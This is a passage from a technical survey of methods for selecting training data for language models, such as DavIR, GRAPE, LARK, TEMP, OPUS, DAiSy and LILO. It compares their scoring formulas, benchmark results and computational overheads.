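Suppose fine-tuning lowers the loss on a short response from 3.0 to 2.0 and on a long one from 0.8 to 0.4. The plain difference ranks the short response first, by 1.0 to 0.4, but DavIR divides the difference by the starting loss and so ranks the long one first, by 0.50 to 0.33. Dividing by the reference model's loss would give the same order, because both versions depend only on the ratio of the two losses. TACS uses the same fraction as DavIR but trains its reference model on target examples instead of the pool itself. For Gemma-2B on Alpaca, the score's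 correlation with length fell from 0.75 to 0.30, although on a small set of programming problems it rose from 0.39 to 0.62.

The main result is that training on 3,000 Alpaca examples, or 6% of the dataset, produced better models than training on all 52,000. At both 7 and 13 billion parameters, GPT-4 and human judges preferred the answers of the LLaMA model trained on the small set. The paper's more detailed comparison on Gemma-2B doesn't support the 6% figure. The table shows the percentage of the time an automatic judge preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to GPT-4's. The model trained on the full dataset scored 18.3%.

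| Examples kept | Random | Plain difference of losses | EL2N, lowest scores | DavIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10.6 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| 6,000 | 16.1 | 15.8 | 17.6 | 20.2 |
| 10,000 | 17.6 | 16.7 | 18.5 | 19.7 |

With 3,000 examples, DavIR did no better than random choice and much worse than the full dataset. With 6,000, about 12% of the data, it did better than the full dataset. The plain difference of losses did worse than random choice at all eight sizes Zhou and colleagues tried, from 3,000 to 10,000. For this model, the difference was a useful score only when divided by the starting loss. EL2N worked better when it kept the easiest examples than when it kept the hardest, the reverse of the usual advice for images.

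DavIR has other limits. The reference model trains on the examples it later scores, so memorisation can distort the scores. On GSM8K, which has about 7,500 training problems, accuracy rose almost in proportion to the number of examples, and DavIR gave no clear gain. The selected data also didn't transfer well between models. Only 516 of the top 800 examples for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA were also in the top 800 for the 13-billion one. Training the 7-billion model on 8,000 examples gave better results than training it on the full dataset when the examples were selected with its own scores (1.125 on a scale where 1 is a tie), but worse when they were selected with the 13-billion model's scores (0.825).

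Like a data map, DavIR needs a full training run first, so it saves computation only if several runs use its scores. The results for the two LLaMA models suggest that those runs should use the same base model.

### GRAPE: the response the model finds most probable

Many public datasets contain the same instructions with different responses. GRAPE, which Zhang and colleagues compared with *SmallToLarge (S2L)*, keeps every instruction and picks the response to which the base model gives the highest probability. It selects for low loss, while most methods in this field select for high loss. It compares only responses to the same instruction, so it doesn't fill the dataset with easy questions. The aim is to teach the model without pulling it far from what it learned in pretraining.

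With a pool of 1.03 million responses to 350,400 instructions, GRAPE's average scores were 35.9 for Llama-3.1-8B, 31.9 for Mistral-7B and 48.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. These were 2.5 to 3.8 points higher than the scores from training on a random response to each instruction, and 1.7 to 3.8 points higher than those from training on all the responses. Picking the least probable response did worse than random choice on all three models, by 2.0 to 3.5 points, so probability is clearly informative here. The average counts AlpacaEval, an automatic judge of conversational answers, twice. On the other four tests, GRAPE's lead over random choice for Qwen2.5-7B was only 1.3 points.

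GRAPE needs no reference model or gradients to select responses, only one forward pass of the learner over every response. If a training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, this scoring takes about a third as much as training on all the responses for one epoch. Training on the selected third takes about another third, so GRAPE gets a better result than training on everything with about two thirds of the computation. It takes about twice as much computation as training on one random response to each instruction. Zhang and colleagues also compare GRAPE with Tulu-3, a public model built from the same Llama base, and report that GRAPE used about a sixth of the training computation. Counting the scoring passes raises this to more than a third.

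Choosing the most probable response can backfire when a model's own responses are among the options. A base model should find text from a fine-tuned version of itself the most probable, but when Zhang and colleagues trained three models on such responses, the models' average scores were 4 to 7 points lower than with the original dataset. The researchers suggest that self-written responses have too little variety. GRAPE therefore depends on a pool of good responses from other models and picks the most probable of them.

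### LARK: reasoning traces a student can learn

Developers often train a small model, the student, to imitate step-by-step solutions from larger models, the teachers. Each solution is called a reasoning trace, and one problem can have many correct traces. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, ask which of them the student will learn fastest. Their measure of learnability is the rate at which training would lower the loss:

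rate = (length of the gradient)² / loss

The formula comes from treating gradient descent as a continuous process. The loss then falls at a speed equal to the squared length of the gradient, which is the rate times the loss. Because the loss shrinks in proportion to its own size, it decays exponentially, and a higher rate makes it decay faster. Tracking the rate throughout training would require doing the full training run, so Yu and colleagues assume that it never falls far below its starting value. This is plausible when fine-tuning changes the parameters only a little.

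They also avoid computing gradients. For each token they take the squared length of the error vector, which is the square of EL2N, and use it in place of the squared gradient. With these approximations, the score of a trace is proportional to:

2 × (average squared error) − r × (average loss)

Here r is the total of the average squared errors over all the traces for the problem, divided by the total of their average losses. Three invented traces show how the score behaves:

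| Trace | Average loss | Average squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Q | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| R | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The errors add up to 1.6 and the losses to 4.0, so r is 0.4. LARK picks Q, whereas GRAPE would pick P, which already has a high probability under the student, and selection by loss would pick R. The squared error for one token can't exceed 2, but the loss has no upper limit, so subtracting the loss penalises traces full of tokens to which the student gives almost no probability. LARK also favours traces on which the student puts its probability on one wrong token rather than spreading it over many, because the squared error is then larger. If LARK keeps two traces, it weights them by how far they score above the best one left out, which gives Q a weight of 60% and R 40%.

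One of the approximations assumes that the gradients of different traces are nearly at right angles, which is a strong assumption when the 33 traces all solve the same problem. Yu and colleagues report that the shortcut still stays close to the exact score on real models.

They tested it on 5,000 mathematics problems, each with three traces from each of 11 teachers. The table gives the average percentage score over four mathematics and science tests. A question counts as correct if any of five attempts is right.

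| Student | Traces per problem | Before training | Random | GRAPE | LARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1 | 40.7 | 48.4 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 53.7 | 63.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1 | 23.4 | 32.8 | 31.6 | 41.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 3 | 23.4 | 34.9 | 34.8 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 10.8 | 21.0 | 13.2 | 26.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 10.8 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 29.1 |

LARK beat random choice by 5 to 10 points in every row, while GRAPE at best matched it. On the two smaller students, none of the seven baselines beat random choice by as much as two points. The baselines included picking the longest trace and asking a language model to judge quality. Although GRAPE had worked with ordinary instructions, it most likely failed here because a probable trace is one the student could nearly have written, so the student learns little about reasoning from it. The traces LARK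 picked for Qwen-2.5-7B were much less familiar to the student, which gave their tokens an average probability of 0.28, compared with 0.45 over all the traces.

The evidence for LARK is weaker than it appears in the table. The published standard deviations come from repeating the test, not the training, with different random seeds, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Part of the benefit may come from choosing good teachers. Across the 11 teachers, the average LARK score had a correlation of 0.69 with the accuracy of a Qwen-2.5-7B student trained only on that teacher's traces. On AMC, a set of competition problems, students of the highest-scoring teachers exceeded 65%, compared with 61.5% for training on three random traces per problem and 76.3% for training on three chosen by LARK.

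LARK takes as little computation per trace as any method that runs the student, but it has to score 33 traces to select one. By the three-pass estimate, that scoring takes as much computation as training on the selected traces for 11 epochs. The total is small because there are only 5,000 problems, and the teachers probably used much more computation to generate the 165,000 traces, of which the student trained on 5,000 or 15,000.

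## Can selection work without a separate reference model?

LARK scores a reasoning trace with the student's own predictions, so it doesn't require training a second model. Other methods still make a comparison, but with something already available, such as an older or noisy copy of the learner, or the learner's gradient on a target set. These substitutes still add overhead, and several don't measure learnability.

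### An older copy of the learner

The simplest substitute is the learner itself at an earlier point in training. Here are three invented examples, with their losses under the older copy and under the learner now:

| Example | Older copy's loss | Learner's loss | Older minus learner's | Learner's minus older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| J | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| K | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

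The learner has made progress on H and partly forgotten J, and its loss on K hasn't changed. K could be noise or an example it will learn later. A stronger reference model could often distinguish the two, but an older copy of the learner is usually no better than the current one. Comparing the two copies' losses can show progress or forgetting, depending on which loss is subtracted from which.

*ssToken* selects tokens in instruction tuning by the base model's loss minus the learner's current loss, so it favors tokens on which the learner has improved most. This is the learnability score with the sign reversed and the base model as the reference. *ssToken* would therefore rank H first. The idea is that a token whose loss has already fallen is neither noise nor something the model knew from the start. At the first step the two models are identical, so the choice is nearly random.

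Separately from loss, the method measures how much attention goes to the instruction for each response token. Attention is the weight a language model gives to earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. The final score is half loss and half attention, and the learner trains on the top 60% of response tokens, or 80% for the largest model. The table shows the average score over ten general tests after one epoch on 50,000 examples.

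| Model | All tokens | Random tokens | Rho-1 | Loss part alone | Attention part alone | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.35 | 49.82 | 51.65 | 52.02 | 51.31 | 52.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.49 | 57.42 | 59.01 | 58.61 | 57.80 | 59.44 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 64.50 | 64.62 | 64.80 | 64.63 | 65.62 | 65.84 |

The headline gain of 4.3% is relative, equal to 2.15 points on the smallest model. More than half of it comes from one question-answering test, TyDiQA, where the score rose from 39.5 to 51.0. Still, selecting tokens by loss alone did about as well as Rho-1, which needed a reference model trained on 10,000 carefully chosen examples. On Qwen-2.5-14B, selecting by loss did no better than selecting at random, and attention accounted for nearly all of the gain.

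Selecting tokens without a separate reference model avoids training one, but still requires an extra forward pass to compute the base model's loss on every token. By the three-pass estimate, this pass adds about a third to the computation, although *ssToken* reports only a marginal increase in running time. As with Rho-1, leaving tokens out doesn't shorten training.

*Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (Sujit, Nath and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the losses in the opposite order. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards for its actions. Many such programs store past experiences in a buffer and train on them repeatedly. A network predicts the total future reward of each action, and the loss is the squared difference between that prediction and a target, which is the reward received plus the predicted value of the next situation. To keep the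 target steady, the algorithm computes it with a lagging copy of the network, called the target network.

An older method, prioritized experience replay, draws the experiences with the highest loss most often. It has the usual weakness that an experience whose reward depends on a coin toss keeps a high loss forever. Sujit and colleagues instead score each experience by the network's loss minus the target network's loss. Both losses are high for the coin toss, so its score is small. They set negative scores to zero and add a small constant so that every experience has some chance of selection.

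The score adds little computation, since the target network already exists and scoring needs only one more forward pass through it. Sujit and colleagues found a negligible change in running time. Their method outperformed prioritized replay on average across four families of benchmarks, including Atari games, with five runs each.

It is doubtful that the score measures learnability. The paper defines learnability as a steady fall in an example's loss, but a steady fall leaves the current network with a lower loss than its older copy, so the score is zero. The score is positive when the current network does worse than the older copy, as on J. The paper counts this as an advantage because the program revisits what it has forgotten. The method is therefore closer to Toneva and colleagues' forgetting counts than to RHO-LOSS. New experiences enter the buffer with the highest priority, so the program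 will probably train on them at least once whatever their score.

### Noise in place of a training history

*SmallToLarge (S2L)* groups examples by their losses at successive checkpoints of a small model. For long reasoning traces this means reading every trace many times, and some traces run to tens of thousands of tokens. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, make artificial checkpoints by disturbing the parameters of the pretrained model, and read only the start of each trace. Their method, TEMP, has two stages. The first looks for difficult problems:

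1. Add random noise to the model's parameters until its loss on the first 100 tokens of a trace is two to three times as high as before.
2. Compute this loss for every trace, split each data source into an easier and a harder group, and discard the easier one.
3. Share out the places among the sources. A source gets more if its remaining traces have a high loss under noise and if the noise raised their loss a lot.

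The second stage looks for variety:

1. Fine-tune the model, and take the difference between its new and old parameters as a direction.
2. Save a few checkpoints farther and farther along that direction, with some noise, until the loss has roughly tripled.
3. Record each trace's loss on its first 1,000 tokens at every checkpoint, group traces with similar lists of losses, and sample from the groups.

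A pretrained model can have a low loss on a hard problem because it has memorised something similar. The noise is meant to expose this, since Jin and colleagues argue that it easily disrupts such memories but not general skills. The first 100 tokens are useful because reasoning models usually begin by restating the problem and picking out what matters, which took an average of 95 tokens on M23K, a set of medical questions. A model's restatement is more predictable for easy problems than for hard ones.

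To check the idea, Jin and colleagues had another language model, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, rate the difficulty of the M23K problems. The noisy loss on the first 100 tokens agreed with these ratings better than trace length, a common stand-in for difficulty. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the selected medical and mathematical traces gave results up to 1.7% better than those of existing selection methods, and they report that the method is 91% more token-efficient.

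Suppose a trace has 10,000 tokens and the second stage uses five checkpoints. TEMP processes 100 tokens once and 1,000 tokens five times, for a total of 5,100, whereas five passes over the whole trace would process 50,000. But TEMP still requires some training, because the second stage needs a fine-tuned model before any selection has happened.

A later paper, *From Weeks to Hours* (2026), reduces that computation. It fine-tunes only a small set of added parameters, on a small sample of the data, and derives several directions from them instead of one. It also sets the size of each disturbance more carefully. The largest stops where the loss no longer curves upward like a parabola, and a smaller one stops where the loss has risen half as much. More importantly, the teacher model writes only the opening tokens of each trace before the filter discards some problems, then finishes the traces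 for the rest. In LARK's experiments the teachers probably used far more computation than the scoring did, so filtering early could save more computation than the changes to scoring.

TEMP's first stage estimates difficulty and its second estimates similarity, so neither measures learnability. A trace that opens with nonsense would also have a high loss under noise, and Jin and colleagues say that the noisy loss picks out anomalous and ambiguous examples as well as hard ones. TEMP has no second model that has learnt the material and could tell the hard examples from the others, so it depends on the traces being good to begin with.

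### Agreement with a target gradient

In pretraining, the main substitutes for a reference model estimate how much an update on a candidate document would lower the loss on a chosen target set. Most compare gradients. If the candidate's gradient points the same way as the target set's, training on the candidate should lower the loss on the target set.

Evans and colleagues' result for reference models one update ahead of the learner implies that gradient agreement amounts to the learnability score for an imaginary reference model that has just taken a single step on the target data. Nobody has to train this model, but it differs from the learner only in what one step on the target set could teach, so the target matters even more than the reference data did for JEST.

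MATES, *OPUS* and DAiSy compute this quantity in different ways.

At the end of each training stage, **MATES** takes one training step on each of thousands of probe documents, using a separate copy of the model each time, and records how much the loss on the target set changes. A BERT model learns to predict these changes from the text. It then scores a pool of documents five times as large as the next stage needs, and the best-scoring fifth goes into training.

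***OPUS*** calculates gradients for all the candidates at every step. Modern training algorithms don't follow the raw gradient. They rescale it using a record of earlier gradients, so OPUS applies the same rescaling to each candidate before comparing it with the target. It compresses gradients of up to 10 million numbers into 8,192 to save memory and arithmetic. The score is:

score = η × (candidate's update · target gradient) − η² × (candidate's update · sum of updates already chosen)

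Here η is the learning rate. The second term lowers the score of a document that repeats what is already in the batch, such as a near-copy of a document already chosen. OPUS then draws documents at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, because always taking the top-scoring ones gave a lower average over ten tests (40.5, compared with 41.75).

The target set contains the documents in the training corpus that most resemble the benchmark questions, 30 million tokens in total. The experiments trained language models of 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, using two optimisers for each size. OPUS beat random selection in all four cases, raising the average score on the ten tests by 0.5 to 2.1 points.

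One of these gains comes mostly from a single test, a set of pronoun puzzles called WSC. For the larger model trained with the Muon optimiser, the average rose from 40.29 to 41.75, but without WSC the gain shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.3. OPUS scored 48.08 on WSC, while nearly every other method scored exactly 36.54 or 38.46. The same model gained 2 points on average over six tests that weren't used to build the target set, which is better evidence that selection helped.

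**DAiSy** computes gradient agreement during training with little extra arithmetic, because an example's gradient in each layer is the product of two lists of numbers that training already computes. DAiSy fits its linear formula to predict these agreement values.

The raw values contain extreme outliers, and a single document can account for about 15% of the variance in a step. DAiSy therefore fits the formula to ranks. In a batch of four documents, the ranks always become −1.15, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.15. DAiSy collects these labels every fourth step and refits the formula every tenth.

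### How much depends on the learner?

Fan and Jaggi included a baseline that shows how much of DAiSy's gain depends on the state of the model. It ranks documents without using the model, by how closely their embeddings resemble the target set's average embedding. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on the five tests that supplied the target questions.

| Learner | Candidates per document used | Random text | Resemblance to target | DAiSy |
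|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 4 | 48.4 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| 124 million parameters | 64 | 48.4 | 54.3 | 56.3 |
| 720 million parameters | 4 | 55.1 | 58.3 | 58.8 |
| 720 million parameters | 64 | 55.1 | 60.7 | 63.1 |

Resemblance alone gives 70% to 90% of the gain. The learner's existing knowledge matters a little when there are few candidates and more when there are many. The researchers trained each model only once, so the smallest differences could be noise.

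Steering a model towards a target can also make it worse on other text. With 64 candidates for each document used, DAiSy raised the smaller model's loss on ordinary web text from 2.89 to 3.28, increasing its perplexity by almost half. MATES improved the benchmark loss much less than DAiSy did, but left the loss on web text unchanged.

Knowing the learner's current state matters more when data repeat. The versions of DAiSy that overfitted to a supply of 10 billion tokens remembered labels over hundreds or thousands of steps. A version whose memory covered only about 40 steps did not overfit and reached a benchmark loss of 3.33, compared with about 3.52 for random text. Penalising documents whose gradients agreed with recent updates helped further and required almost no extra computation. A learnability score is supposed to detect two things, one of which is whether the model has already learnt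 an example, and here an online estimate detected that without a reference model.

### Conflicting overhead figures

Published overheads differ widely. Fan and Jaggi timed all three methods on the 124-million-parameter model, but two of the methods compete with their own. The table compares their measurements with the original papers' figures, with plain training set to 1. The original figures for MATES are derived from the selection shares that Luo and colleagues collected.

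| Method | In its own paper | As Fan and Jaggi measured it |
|---|---|---|
| *OPUS* | 1.05 | 4.35 or 7.27 |
| MATES | 1.28 (410 million parameters), 1.13 (one billion) | 2.31 or 2.67 |
| DAiSy | 1.13 to 1.51 (124 million), 1.06 to 1.12 (720 million) | |

The gap for MATES arises because its BERT scorer is about as large as a 124-million-parameter learner and processes five times as much text, so selection takes a large share of the total.

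The gap for OPUS is larger, partly because of sequence length. OPUS scores only the first 512 tokens of each candidate sequence. Its experiments used sequences of 6,144 or 24,576 tokens, so scoring two candidates for each one trained on meant reading 17% or 4% as many tokens as training did. Fan and Jaggi used sequences of 2,048 tokens, which raises the share to 50%. They also tried selecting single documents, which gave better results per token but took 7.27 times as long as plain training.

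Even 50% more tokens can't make training four times slower. The rest of the slowdown probably comes from the gradient arithmetic and unoptimised code, since the direct implementation in OPUS was also about 3.5 times slower than random selection. Both sets of figures can therefore be accurate. The low one requires careful engineering and long sequences, but the first 512 tokens cover only a small part of a long sequence. Documents in Fan and Jaggi's multilingual collection average about 960 tokens, so a sequence of 24,576 tokens might hold 25 of them, and the first 512 tokens would cover about half of one.

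*Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on training a 120-billion-parameter model, describes using OPUS when the model had 5 billion parameters. The team scored candidates only once every ten steps and chose enough for all ten. This spread out the scoring time, but the later steps trained on documents chosen for a slightly older version of the model. Even with this schedule, scoring made training clearly slower overall than the training steps alone.

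DAiSy's figures also exclude the computation needed to embed every candidate document before training starts. By a rough operation count, embedding a token takes a fifth as much arithmetic as training the smaller learner on it. Embedding four candidates for each document used would then add 0.8 of an ordinary run, and embedding 64 would add about 13 runs. The actual amount is lower if the embedding model processes only the start of each document, and many training runs can share the embeddings. But training a single small model this way probably takes more computation than the 1.13 to 1.51 in the table.

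### Success rates and probe runs

When a language model learns by reinforcement, there is often no written solution whose loss one could measure. The model attempts a question several times, and a checker marks each final answer right or wrong. *LILO* (2025) defines the learnability of a question as the variance of success. If the model succeeds with probability p, this is:

learnability = p × (1 − p)

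The value is largest, 0.25, when p is 0.5, and zero when the model always or never succeeds.

A common kind of training update makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the average for that question, and less likely if it is below. The formula p(1 − p) is the average squared difference between the attempts' rewards and that average. It is zero when all the attempts succeed or all fail, and the model then learns nothing from the question. The same arithmetic limits variability on a data map, so the questions LILO scores highest are similar to the ambiguous examples.

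This method needs no reference model, but estimating p takes extra attempts. If the model tries four questions eight times each for every question it trains on, it generates 32 answers and trains on only eight. The other 24 take a lot of compute because the model has to write every answer token by token.

A few attempts also give a poor estimate of the success rate on hard questions, where it matters most. If the model solves a hard question 5% of the time, eight attempts all fail 66% of the time, and the question then scores zero. A question with a wrong answer on file also scores zero, and the program should drop that one. But a true-or-false question on which the model guesses gets the highest possible score. Variance in success gives an update something to act on, which is part of learnability, but it does not mean that the model will improve.

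*TrajVal* (2026) estimates learnability directly, from how the model responds to training in a short probe run. This stays close to the original meaning of the term. The probe takes extra compute, and the method works only if the probe's ranking holds for the rest of the run. That isn't certain, because an example that a model learns late can look just like noise in a short probe.
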